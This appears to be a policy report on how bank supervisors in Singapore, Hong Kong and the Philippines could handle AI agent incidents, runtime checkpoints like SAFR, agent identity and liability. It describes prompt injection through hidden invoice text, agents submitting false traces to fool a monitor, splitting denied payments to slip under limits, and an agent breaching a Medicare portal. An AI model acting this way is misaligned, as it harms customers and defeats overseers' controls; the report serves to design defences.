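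The other new documents mostly concern attackers who use AI. On 2 June 2026 the HKMA issued a circular on cyber resilience against AI-enabled threats, along with a code of practice for banks designated under the critical infrastructure law, according to RegAlert's *Cybersecurity regulation in Hong Kong*. The BSP's Memorandum No. M-2026-034 recommends ways to manage the cybersecurity risks of the most advanced AI, and Baker McKenzie's (2026) summary mentions no new reporting duty. Philippine banks therefore have new advice on AI-enabled attacks but no instructions on when to tell the BSP that their own chatbots have misled people.

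### India's proposed form

India came closer to a dedicated scheme. In August 2025, a committee on the responsible use of AI in finance, set up by the Reserve Bank of India, the country's central bank, recommended that financial regulators create a reporting framework specifically for AI incidents and attached a sample form. The committee wanted regulators to be tolerant of firms that report in good faith, because it thought fear of punishment would discourage prompt reporting.

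A dedicated form for AI incidents lets a bank report that a system gave wrong answers while running normally, which an outage form has no obvious place for. If the form asks which AI system was involved and whom it harmed, the supervisor can also compare incidents across banks that use the same supplier.

The Reserve Bank of India does not appear to have made the form compulsory, and the committee's recommendations do not bind banks by themselves. The Reserve Bank's *Draft Directions (RE-wise)* (2026), which propose cybersecurity and technology-risk rules for commercial banks, include chapters on conventional subjects such as security operations centres and information systems audits.

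### A wrong fee quoted to 4,000 customers

In a hypothetical case, a bank's chatbot tells 4,000 mortgage customers over three weeks that repaying early costs S$3,000, when the real fee is S$1,500. The chatbot never goes offline and nobody hacks it. If 5% of these customers decided against switching to a cheaper loan that would have saved them S$2,500 each, they would lose S$500,000 in total, and few would complain.

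In Singapore the bank probably does not have to notify MAS under the technology notices. There was no security breach, so the duty to notify depends on whether a critical system failed. A chatbot could count as critical, because the definition depends on the effect of a failure and, as Financier Worldwide's *Systems check* pointed out, can include systems that do not need high availability. But the notices measure failure mainly by downtime and recovery time, which suggests that a system has failed only if it stops working. A bank could argue that a chatbot giving false answers has also failed and that 4,000 wrong quotations materially affect its service, though its lawyers would probably not insist on that reading.

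A Hong Kong bank would have more reason to notify its supervisor. The HKMA's reminder to banks focuses on disruptions to critical services, but "significant incident" is broad enough that one fee error affecting 4,000 customers could reasonably count. The HKMA also expects banks to contact affected customers, which would help more here than notifying the supervisor, because customers who hear within a few days may still be able to refinance.

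In the Philippines, the two-hour rule would not apply because the error is neither a cyber incident nor a disruption of service. The bank might have to file an operational-risk report if it expected to pay substantial compensation, or a reputational-risk report if newspapers covered the error. Because these duties depend on harm to the bank, customers could lose a great deal without either applying.

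ASIFMA raised a related problem with timing, using the example of a database error that seems trivial at night but becomes a serious incident when the usual morning restart fails, leaving the firm in breach of a deadline it did not know about. A chatbot's errors become serious in the same gradual way. One wrong quotation is not an incident but 4,000 are, and there is no clear point in between at which they become one. The reporting period therefore has to start when the bank learns that the error is systematic, which might be very late if the bank does not test its chatbot.

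### Forty payments outside the agent's instructions

The second case has fewer victims but looks more alarming. Customers have allowed a bank's AI agent to pay regular bills of up to S$500 each from companies they have paid before. One afternoon it sends 40 payments averaging S$1,000 to new recipients, S$40,000 in total. Staff notice the next morning.

The payment system worked, accurately carrying out every instruction it received. Whether the bank must report depends largely on why the agent acted as it did. If the agent misread some invoices, there was no break-in. If a criminal hid instructions in those invoices, the event looks much more like a security breach, and in Hong Kong it may also be an IT-related fraud. Even then, a bank in Singapore would have to decide whether 40 payments materially affected its service to customers, and could plausibly conclude that they did not.

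| | Wrong fee, 4,000 customers | 40 payments outside instructions |
|---|---|---|
| MAS | Probably not reportable | Probably not reportable, unless a breach had a material effect |
| HKMA | Arguably a significant incident | Reportable if fraud, otherwise arguable |
| BSP | Not a cyber incident, possibly an operational-risk event | Reportable if a major cyber-related incident, otherwise possibly an operational-risk event |

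A bank often learns that an AI agent exceeded its limits before it knows why. It may need a week to work out whether somebody tricked the agent with hidden instructions. If it waits to report the incident until it is sure, the same instructions could reach agents at other banks. A reporting rule based on what the agent did, rather than why, would avoid this delay.

### Choosing a trigger for AI

The simplest trigger is the number of customers affected. American banks must report a computer-security incident that disrupts service to "a material portion of its customer base", among other triggers, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *Cybersecurity incident notification rules for financial institutions*. For a bank with two million customers, 4,000 is 0.2%, which hardly seems material. One test in the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act is whether an incident affects 10% of the customers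 who use the service. If 30,000 people had asked this chatbot about mortgages, 4,000 would be 13% and would meet that test. A fixed number is harder to argue about, provided the bank counts everyone affected by the same fault. A limit of 1,000 customers a day would miss an error that affects 190 a day for three weeks.

A reporting threshold based on money moved suits agents better than chatbots. The bank can find the S$40,000 in its records, but the S$500,000 that mortgage customers failed to save doesn't appear in any account. A high threshold also misses the worst cases for individuals, since a S$5,000 loss is small for a bank but may be all the money a customer has.

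A trigger based on the agent's mandate, the stated limits within which it may act, would catch the 40 payments whatever their cause or size. But a bank could avoid reporting by writing very broad mandates, and the number of reports could be very large. If 30 banks each ran an agent that took 10,000 actions a day and 0.1% of these exceeded the mandate, the supervisor would receive 300 reports a day, or about 110,000 a year. At 15 minutes each, reading them would occupy about 16 full-time staff, and most of the reports would be of little interest.

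Financial supervisors already know the problem of over-reporting from reports of suspected money laundering. Előd Takáts (2011) called it "crying wolf". In his model, heavy fines for missing a suspicious payment lead banks to report payments that are barely suspicious, which makes the useful reports harder to find. He found American evidence consistent with the model, and suggested lower fines combined with a fee for each report. A fee might work for money laundering, but it seems a poor idea for AI incidents while supervisors still hear about so few of them.

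Triggers can also be too vague. Before British regulators consulted on new rules, many firms were unclear about which incidents to report and when, according to *Operational incident and third party reporting incidents*. Trinidad and Tobago encourages firms to notify when they are uncertain. The Central Bank of Trinidad and Tobago's *Instructions for Completing the Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Form* also lists incidents that breach a firm's own risk limits as a trigger, which is close to a mandate rule. Both ideas would be easy to apply to agents.

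A near miss is an error that a control stopped, such as an unauthorised payment that a runtime check blocked. Barbados's Financial Services Commission already requires firms to report unsuccessful attempts at cyber incidents, in *Reporting Cyber Incidents* (2025). The best evidence that near misses are worth collecting comes from aviation. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain on its approach to Washington's Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

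The United States set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. Pilots and controllers report errors to NASA, which removes their names, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations reported within ten days. NASA's role mattered because pilots were wary of admitting errors to the regulator, which could suspend their licences. The system now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year. Because reporting is voluntary, the totals don't show how common an error is, but the reports are useful for finding hazards.

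In 2001, Denmark's parliament passed a law that made incident reports by aviation staff confidential and protected the staff from punishment. Peter Nørbjerg, who worked for the country's air traffic control service, wrote in 2003 that the service received 980 reports in the first year, up from 15 the year before. The increase was presumably due to more reporting rather than more danger. A financial supervisor can hardly promise never to penalise a bank that harms its customers, but it could promise not to penalise a bank merely for near misses that it reports.

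A supervisor could combine these triggers in two tiers. Banks would notify it within a day if one fault misinformed more than 1,000 customers, if an agent moved more than S$100,000 without authority, or if an agent exceeded its mandate and the bank could not quickly explain why. For everything else, they would send monthly totals of the actions that exceeded a mandate, the number that controls blocked, and the money and customers involved. The mortgage error would need notice within a day, as would the 40 payments unless the bank found the cause that morning. Routine reports would become a few lines in a spreadsheet, where the supervisor could easily see a sudden jump at several banks.

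The figures of 1,000 and S$100,000 are guesses. The HKMA could produce better ones by counting how often agents in its current trials exceed their limits. Monthly totals would also help expose under-reporting, because a bank that reports no errors from a busy agent for a year either has an excellent system or isn't checking for errors.

### The Medicare portal

None of these triggers helps if the company that knows about an incident has no duty to report it. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached an Australian data portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and the government learned of it only in September. Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

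The delay did little damage on this occasion, but for about three months the government could not check what the agent had reached, look for similar intrusions elsewhere, warn other agencies or know that the effects were minor. Australia does have deadlines for reporting breaches. Its banks and insurers, for instance, must tell their supervisor about a serious security incident within 72 hours. But these duties generally fall on the organisation that holds the data or runs the system, and in this case the disclosure had to come from the maker of the intruding agent.

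On 6 October 2026, CNA's *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses* (2026) said there had been no reported cyberattack by an unsupervised AI agent on Singapore's government agencies. This does not rule out unreported attacks, and Australia could have made the same statement in August.

Financial supervisors could close part of this gap through the firms they license. American supervisors require companies that serve banks to alert those banks to serious disruptions, and a bank in Singapore or Manila could write a similar duty into its contract with an AI supplier. The contract could require the supplier to notify the bank within a day of learning that its agent had exceeded its limits on the bank's systems, and the bank could then pass the news on. It would not cover an agent sent by a stranger. The bank would have to detect that intrusion itself, and it could hardly warn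 anyone about the agent without knowing whose it was.

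## Checking an agent's identity and authority before it acts

A bank that knows whose agent it is dealing with, and checks each action before it takes effect, should have fewer incidents to report. On 3 July 2026, MAS and a group of financial firms published a white paper on how to do this, *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime* (SAFR).

### Why tests before release are not enough

Suppose a bank tests a bill-paying agent on 6,000 invoices and finds no serious error. By the rule of three, it can claim that the agent gets fewer than one invoice in 2,000 badly wrong. Two months after launch, a telephone company changes the layout of its bills, and the agent reads a customer reference number, 4821, as the amount due. The bank's claim was honest, but it applied only to invoices like those in the test. An agent also reacts to account balances, emails and other software, in combinations nobody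 tested. Wang, Singhal and colleagues likewise argue in *MI9* that checks before deployment cannot fully show banks how their agents will behave in use.

A runtime check tests a proposed action once the system is in use, before the action takes effect. Here, ordinary software would compare S$4,821 with the agent's limit of S$500 and stop the payment, without needing to know why the agent misread the bill. Banks have long done something similar with cards, approving or declining each purchase in a second or two. With an agent, they also have to check who is acting and on whose authority.

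If the agent and the check fail independently, the chance of a payment above the limit getting through is the agent's error rate multiplied by the check's miss rate. Suppose the agent takes 10,000 actions a day and proposes a payment above its limit once in 5,000 actions, or twice a day. If the check misses one in 10,000 of these payments, one gets through about every 14 years. But a check that relies on the agent's description of the recipient as "the usual electricity company" will repeat the agent's mistake, so the check needs to look up the account number in the bank's records.

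Staff cannot check each action as quickly as an agent can take it. Akka, which sells software for running agents, quotes the white paper as calling traditional oversight of each action "operationally impossible". Agents still need testing before release, because a runtime check can stop a payment that breaks a rule but not a badly worded answer or a poor choice among permitted funds.

### How SAFR works

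*SAFR Assumes You Have Treblle* (Boksic, 2026) reports that MAS produced the 22-page white paper with eight industry members, including HSBC, J.P. Morgan Chase, Mastercard and Visa. Treblle sells software that monitors traffic between computer systems, so the article is partly an advertisement, but it describes the framework in useful detail. The white paper identifies three gaps in how firms now control agents. First, firms check models before deployment and audit results afterwards, but have no controls at the moment an agent acts. Second, when an agent refers something to a person, it does so by email or a dashboard flag, with no deadline and no record for auditors. Third, each firm has built its own safeguards, which do not work with those of other firms.

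SAFR puts a checkpoint between an agent's decision and its execution. For each proposed action, the agent submits a "governance envelope", a structured record of what it intends to do, why, and what evidence supports it. The envelope includes a trace of the tools the agent used, the data it retrieved and the checks it made. Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* describes the four components that then process the envelope.

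The system first matches the agent with an entry in the firm's register of agents. If an unregistered program identifies itself as the bill-paying agent, the system stops the payment, however reasonable it looks.

The firm's controls repository holds rules from its own policies, the law, the terms of each product and the customer's mandate. Some controls are simple and give a definite answer, such as a spending limit. Others are specific to AI and often give only a probability, such as a check on whether the evidence in the envelope supports the action.

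The disposition engine compares the action with the relevant controls, then denies it, escalates it to a person, executes it automatically, or lets it proceed but flags it for monitoring, which SAFR calls "observe". Firms set the boundaries between these outcomes based on how easily they can reverse the action, how much money it involves, how badly it could affect the customer, how sensitive it is for regulators, and how unusual it is.

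The audit log records every decision, including the envelope, the mandate, the rules applied, the outcome and its basis, and the time each stage took. The firm can add entries but cannot change old ones without leaving a trace. A common method is to give each entry a short code calculated from its contents and the previous entry's code, so that altering one entry makes all the later codes wrong. Correct codes show that nobody rewrote the log, but not that the entries were accurate when written.

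### One agent, four payments

Suppose a customer lets an agent pay bills of up to S$500 each to companies and people the customer has paid before. The table shows how a bank might set its controls.

| Proposed payment | What the check finds | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| S$92 to the electricity company | Known recipient, under the limit, usual amount | Auto-execute |
| S$310 to the same company a month later | Known recipient, under the limit, over three times the last bill | Observe |
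| S$450 to the landlord, whose invoice gives a new account number | Under the limit and a familiar name, but an unfamiliar account | Escalate |
| S$900 to a shop the customer has never paid | New recipient and over the limit | Deny |

The S$310 bill could be the result of a hot month with the air conditioning on. Electricity companies also generally refund overpayments, so the bank can let the payment through and look for a pattern later.

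The landlord's invoice is more worrying, even though the landlord is a known recipient, because fraudsters often send genuine-looking invoices with their own account number, and the money may be hard to recover. The bank should show the customer the old and new account numbers and suggest phoning the landlord on a number the customer already has. It should also set a deadline for the customer to answer and decide what happens if it passes. Not paying is the safer default, though it might mean a late fee.

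After the denial, the agent might try two payments of S$450 to the shop. Each would be under the limit, but the shop would still be a new recipient. The same two rules would have stopped the 40 payments averaging S$1,000 to new recipients in the earlier example of a bank's agent exceeding its instructions.

Firms have some freedom in how they handle requests slightly outside an agent's mandate. If the mandate has a S$500 limit and the electricity company sends a S$510 bill, the bank could deny the payment, but escalating it would be more helpful because the customer can approve the extra S$10. The agent must not be able to raise its own limit.

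### Building the checkpoint

SAFR is a specification, and MAS does not run a SAFR service that firms can connect to. According to Fintech News Singapore, a firm can build it either through native integration, where the agent itself produces the governance record before each action, or through a gateway, where separate software intercepts the agent's requests to other systems.

With native integration, the checkpoint receives the agent's reasons for acting, but it relies on the agent to report them truthfully. The white paper acknowledges that a sophisticated attack could lead an agent to submit a false but internally consistent trace, Boksic reports. For example, hidden text in the landlord's invoice might cause the agent to record that it had matched the new account number with the lease. A gateway logs the requests the agent actually sent, so its records would show that the agent never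 opened the lease, but not the agent's reasons. A bank with agents that can move a lot of money probably needs both, and should compare their records. Boksic recommends independent traffic records, which Treblle sells, but the argument is sound whoever supplies them.

Several companies contributed case studies, including Mastercard, Visa, Ant International, OCBC and Manulife. In the payments and treasury cases, agents carry out routine transactions within set mandates. These cases are a harder test of a system designed to stop an action in time than cases where agents mostly prepare material for staff.

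### Whether SAFR will become mandatory

SAFR is not binding, so a bank that ignores it breaks no rule. Baker McKenzie (2026) stresses that it sets no supervisory expectations and does not prescribe or anticipate what any future ones would contain. MAS has not committed to making it mandatory.

Some lawyers nevertheless expect SAFR to become less voluntary in practice. Charltons Quantum, a website of the Hong Kong law firm Charltons, advises firms to assume that MAS's inspectors will ask about alignment with SAFR. It notes that the FEAT principles, Veritas and MindForge began as voluntary work with industry and now shape MAS's conversations with firms.

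FEAT's themes took eight years to reach the AI Guidelines of October 2026, and banks still do not have to use the Veritas toolkit. If MAS follows the same pattern, it might well expect a runtime check on high-risk agents without requiring the governance envelope or the four components. The industry consultation on agents that it plans for 2027 would be an obvious time to propose this. Even without such a requirement, an examiner can ask a bank how it would stop a payment outside an agent's mandate, and a bank that has built something like SAFR will have a better answer than one that has only tested the model.

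### When the agent belongs to the customer

A bank can register its own agents, but it knows little about a personal assistant program that a customer has downloaded. Many customers give the program their password so that it can get access. Chia Der Jiun, MAS's managing director, warned against this on 19 November 2026 because there is "insufficient assurance of safety" (Tan, 2026, *MAS to develop Know Your Agent protocol for finance*).

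Sharing a password gives the agent too much power. A customer who only wants a weekly spending summary also lets the agent make transfers and change contact details. The bank sees an ordinary login, so it cannot apply special limits to the agent. To withdraw permission, the customer has to change the password, which people can easily forget to do after deleting an app.

American banks face the same problem. According to Bot Mutiny's *Federal Reserve Governor Warns Agents Could Speed Up Bank Runs* (2026), Governor Michael Barr said on 16 November that major banks had reported agents trying to act inside retail customers' accounts. The banks could not verify every agent's identity, the customer's permission or whether the agent was following instructions. Barr did not say how many accounts were involved.

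MAS plans to develop a common "know your agent" protocol in the next phase of SAFR. The name comes from "know your customer", the identity checks that banks make when someone opens an account. According to The Straits Times, the protocol will give a bank information on who the agent is, whom it represents, what authority and mandate it has, where it comes from and how reliable it is. The bank can then decide what to let the agent do and give it a dedicated secure channel.

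MAS has not published the technical details, but payment companies already have designs that show how it could work. In the Agent Payments Protocol, which Google announced in September 2025, the customer digitally signs a statement of what the agent may buy. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce and anybody can check. A bank receiving a S$92 payment request could confirm that this customer authorised this agent to pay bills of up to S$500 and has not since cancelled the permission. The agent would not need the customer's password.

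Incompatible protocols would be a nuisance for banks and customers. Vaughn (2026) reports in *Ant International, Visa, and Mastercard Agree on Agent Identity Standard* that the three companies have committed to making their competing systems work together, but so far have no specifications, governance or timetable. A protocol backed by a supervisor may help, but one for Singapore alone would be of limited use to an agent that shops worldwide.

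Checking an agent's identity also solves only part of the problem. An agent's signature would still be valid if it had read a malicious web page a minute earlier. Its maker may also have replaced the underlying model overnight, so that last month's reliability record is for a different system. The protocol would need to identify the version as well as the agent, and somebody would have to collect evidence on reliability. Banks should put little weight on makers' ratings of their own agents.

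Letting banks decide which agents to admit, and on what terms, also creates a risk to competition, because a bank has a reason to be strict with an agent that moves customers' savings to whichever bank pays the most interest. The bank could call this caution, and an outsider would struggle to prove otherwise. MAS could reduce the risk by requiring banks to give a reason for refusing an agent, and by comparing how they treat agents that bring deposits in with how they treat agents that take them out.

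### Trials with programmable money

In *Advancing the Future of Finance*, the keynote that contained the warning about passwords, Chia (2026) presented safe AI agents and tokenised markets as the two developments reshaping finance. In tokenised markets, assets exist as digital records that software can transfer directly. MAS will bring agents and tokenised markets together in a sandbox with the Future of Finance Institute, which was announced in 2026 to support pilots and trials.

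Programmable money is digital money that software can move under conditions written in code. One form is a tokenised deposit, a bank deposit represented by a digital token. Another is a stablecoin, a token designed to keep a fixed value against a currency such as the US dollar.

The Straits Times describes two uses for the trials. In corporate treasury management, an agent would monitor a company's cash and the payments it has due, decide when and where to move funds, and move them using tokenised deposits. The company would set the agent's mandate, and the bank would set its own controls and its terms for accepting each instruction. In payment services, customers' agents would pay with digital money after the bank or payment firm had verified the agents' identity and authority and applied its risk controls.

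Programmable money is attractive for this because spending limits can be built into the money itself. MAS explored the idea in 2023 as "purpose bound money", which the recipient can use only under set conditions. A customer could give an agent S$1,500 in tokens that work only for known recipients and only in amounts up to S$500. Even if an attacker took complete control of the agent, the agent could not spend the customer's other savings. But an error in the code would affect every payment that relies on it, and a completed transfer may be harder to reverse than a card purchase. Corporate treasurers seem better first users than households because they have staff to monitor the results.

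### Hong Kong and the Philippines

MAS began with a specification and plans more trials, whereas in Hong Kong the HKMA started with trials, choosing AI agents for them in August 2026, three months before its Project SAGE. That project is too new to have shown much, so the supervised trials in the GenA.I. Sandbox++, which will also test whether one AI system can oversee another, may be the better guide for now.

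Unlike a fixed SAFR rule such as a spending limit, an AI overseer could detect that a payment makes no sense given the customer's last message. But the forged invoice that fooled the agent might fool the overseer too. The overseer would work best as an addition to fixed limits, with the power to stop or escalate a payment but not to approve one that the limits forbid.

The BSP does not appear to have an equivalent to SAFR or the know-your-agent protocol, and its AI memorandum is about AI in general. The closest thing in the Philippines is the fraud monitoring that firms must carry out under the Anti-Financial Account Scamming Act of 2024 and the BSP's rules on technology risk. This monitoring can block a suspicious transfer in progress, which makes it a limited runtime check. But it is designed to detect fraud, so it would probably miss an agent mistakenly paying the customer's electricity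 bill twice. A Philippine bank that wanted to do more could use SAFR, since nothing in it depends on Singapore's law.

### Singapore's cross-sector framework and the Financial Stability Board

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) released a framework for agentic AI in January 2026, which is also voluntary. It has four parts: limiting an agent's risks from the start, making people meaningfully accountable, putting technical controls in place, and helping users to act responsibly. IMDA suggests that organisations manage agents' identities and access rights so that they can trace and control what the agents do. This is close to SAFR's first component, though SAFR describes what happens to each action in much more detail.

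IMDA says that responsibilities tied to fixed workflows fit autonomous agents poorly, and that several parties may be involved at different stages, which makes it unclear who is accountable. It therefore wants organisations to define who is responsible for what, both among their own staff and with outside suppliers. For example, a bank could name one person to set the agent's limits, another to answer escalations at night, and a contact at the supplier who must reply within an hour.

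The Financial Stability Board's proposals of 10 June 2026 call on financial institutions to create safeguards against AI risks, according to PYMNTS's *Agentic AI Risk Catches Eye of Financial Stability Board* (2026). The Board's ideas for agents include identifiers, approval checkpoints and kill switches. An identifier shows which of a bank's agents made a payment. An approval checkpoint holds an action until a person or a rule clears it, and a kill switch turns the agent off.

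An agent keeps acting until staff notice a fault and use the kill switch. If it takes 10,000 actions a day, or about seven a minute, a five-minute delay lets about 35 more go through. Stopping an agent halfway through a task can also do damage. If it has sold a customer's fund but not yet bought the replacement, the customer is left holding cash while prices move. The bank has to decide in advance what the agent should finish, what it should undo, and who contacts the customers affected.

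The Board received responses from companies that sell such controls. One of them, 11/11 AI, compared its design with each of the twelve practices that the Board proposed. It wants the system to produce a signed record that outsiders can verify each time it permits or denies an action, and it presents this as a complement to existing controls on models and data. Such a record would be valuable in a dispute between a customer and a bank, but the comparison shows only that the design fits the proposals, not how many bad payments it would stop.

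The Board cannot impose its proposals and depends on its members to adopt them. Singapore and Hong Kong are members, while the Philippines takes part only through a regional group. MAS and the HKMA will therefore face more pressure than the BSP to reflect the final version in their own documents.

### Who pays when an agent exceeds its instructions

Chia raised a question at the festival but did not answer it: "If agents transact incorrectly or beyond their instruction, who bears responsibility?" Responsibility depends partly on who could have prevented the loss.

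| What happened | Who could most easily have prevented it |
|---|---|
| The bank's own agent pays a bill twice | The bank |
| A customer's agent pays S$900, although the mandate the bank received says S$500 | The bank, by checking the mandate |
| A customer's agent pays a S$300 bill that the customer had told it to ignore | The agent's maker |
| An agent logs in with the customer's password and overspends | The customer or the agent's maker |
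| Hidden instructions in an invoice steer the agent, within its limits | The agent's maker, and possibly the bank that holds the fraudster's account |

The law does not always follow this logic, and existing rules tend to favour the bank when an agent has used the customer's password. MAS's E-Payments User Protection Guidelines tell account users not to disclose their access codes voluntarily to others, and a customer whose recklessness was the main cause of a loss has to bear it. Hong Kong's Code of Banking Practice treats knowingly letting others use a secret code as possible gross negligence, for which the customer can be liable in full. Both documents were written with people in mind, and a customer might argue that using a popular assistant program is not reckless. Chia's public warning weakens that argument in Singapore.

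In the Philippines, the Anti-Financial Account Scamming Act can require a firm that lacked adequate controls to repay lost money. That fits a case where the bank ignored a mandate it had received. It is less clear that the Act helps when no criminal was involved and the agent misunderstood.

A customer might also argue that the payment was never authorised because the software, not the customer, decided to make it. Courts in Singapore seem unlikely to accept this. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a fault on a cryptocurrency exchange led automated programs to trade at about 250 times the market price. The exchange reversed the trades, which the Court of Appeal held was a breach of contract. The court decided whether anyone had knowingly exploited a mistake by looking at what the programmer knew when writing the software. That test suits a program that follows fixed instructions, but the programmer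 of a language model cannot know in advance how it will interpret "pay my usual bills", so the case is only a partial guide.

The maker of the agent is often the party best able to prevent errors, but its terms of service usually limit what it has to pay. It may also have no licence or office in the customer's country. Card companies have more experience with this kind of dispute because they already decide who bears the cost of a contested purchase. Umoh's *What if a rogue AI agent goes on a spending spree?* reports that Mastercard is preparing for the possibility that an agent overspends. KPMG advises firms to adapt their dispute handling so that everyone understands the category "authorized by agent".

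Experience with cash machines suggests putting most of the burden on the bank. Ross Anderson's *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) compared countries where the bank had to prove that a customer had made a disputed withdrawal with countries where the customer had to prove that they had not. American banks, which bore the burden of proof, spent less on security than European banks but suffered less fraud, because they had a reason to spend the money well.

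Refunds for agents' errors may also be cheap if limits are low. Suppose 100,000 customers use agents with a cap of S$500 per payment, and 0.5% of them lose S$300 to an error each year. Refunding them all would cost S$150,000, or S$1.50 per customer. Some customers would make false claims, and some would set careless mandates if they knew the bank would always pay. The bank could refuse to refund losses above a total the customer had chosen, and recover part of the cost from agents' makers by contract. Refunds are affordable only with limits, because a single agent with unrestricted access to a company's accounts could lose more than S$150,000 in one payment.

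### Permitted, but not what the customer wanted

Suppose the customer wants to cancel a gym membership and tells the agent, "I'm leaving my gym, so deal with it." The agent finds a S$320 renewal invoice from the gym and pays it. The gym is a known recipient and the amount is under S$500, so the payment passes every rule in the repository.

Deloitte gives a similar example for banks, in which an agent with ambiguous or incomplete instructions resolves customers' cases faster by denying claims too aggressively. Each denial might be within the agent's authority. The agent has misinterpreted its goal, and limits on amounts or recipients cannot detect that.

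SAFR offers some help because the envelope includes the agent's reason for acting. A control could compare "the customer asked me to deal with the gym" with the payment and detect the mismatch, but this judgement is much less reliable than comparing two numbers. Suppose 60 of 10,000 daily actions are permitted but unwanted. An AI overseer that catches 40 of them and wrongly questions 2% of the rest would raise about 240 queries a day, of which one in six would concern an unwanted action. That may be tolerable if the agent has thousands of customers and each rarely gets a query, but not if the same customer gets three a day.

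A bank can also make unwanted actions easier to undo. It could hold payments to the gym until the evening and show the customer a list of what the agent is about to pay. Customers who glance at the list would catch some errors that no rule could. When a customer sets up the agent, the bank could show what their instructions would have done with last month's bills, which is easier to judge than a page of settings.

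### Small permitted actions that add up

Suppose another customer authorises an agent to move savings between accounts to earn more interest. Every week, the agent finds a slightly better rate and moves S$20,000 for a S$5 fee. Over a year, the customer earns an extra 0.3%, or S$60, but pays S$260 in fees. The customer is S$200 worse off, even though all 52 transfers were within the mandate.

A check that considers one action at a time will approve each transfer. *Model Risk Management for Agentic AI* argues that the main concern with an agentic system should be its "execution trajectory", the whole sequence of steps. The bank could stop the savings agent when the fees over the past three months exceed the extra interest. For the bill-paying agent, it could add a monthly limit of S$1,500 to the existing limit of S$500 per payment. KPMG's advice to limit how fast an agent can act, as well as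 how much it can spend, serves the same purpose.

Running totals need to account for payments proposed at the same time. If an agent has S$500 left for the month and proposes ten payments of S$400 in the same second, the system may approve all ten because none has gone through yet, so it has to reserve the money as soon as it approves a payment. The total should also cover all of a customer's agents, because separate totals would give a customer with three agents three times the intended exposure. Even then, the total is incomplete because a bank cannot see what the customer's agents are doing at other banks.

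The largest sums move when many customers act at once. If 50,000 of a bank's customers have agents that watch for signs of trouble, and each agent moves S$20,000 on the same afternoon, S$1 billion leaves the bank. Each transfer is small, properly authorised and what the customer asked for. Bot Mutiny reports Barr's warning that such a run could develop in minutes. In March 2023, panicked customers of Silicon Valley Bank tried to withdraw US$42 billion in a day, mostly without help from AI.

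SAFR's checkpoint could measure the total, since all the requests would pass through it, but it is less clear what the bank should do next. Denying the transfers would keep people from their own money and might frighten the remaining depositors. Delaying agents' transfers for a few hours would give supervisors time to act, but customers would have a reason to give their agents the password again.
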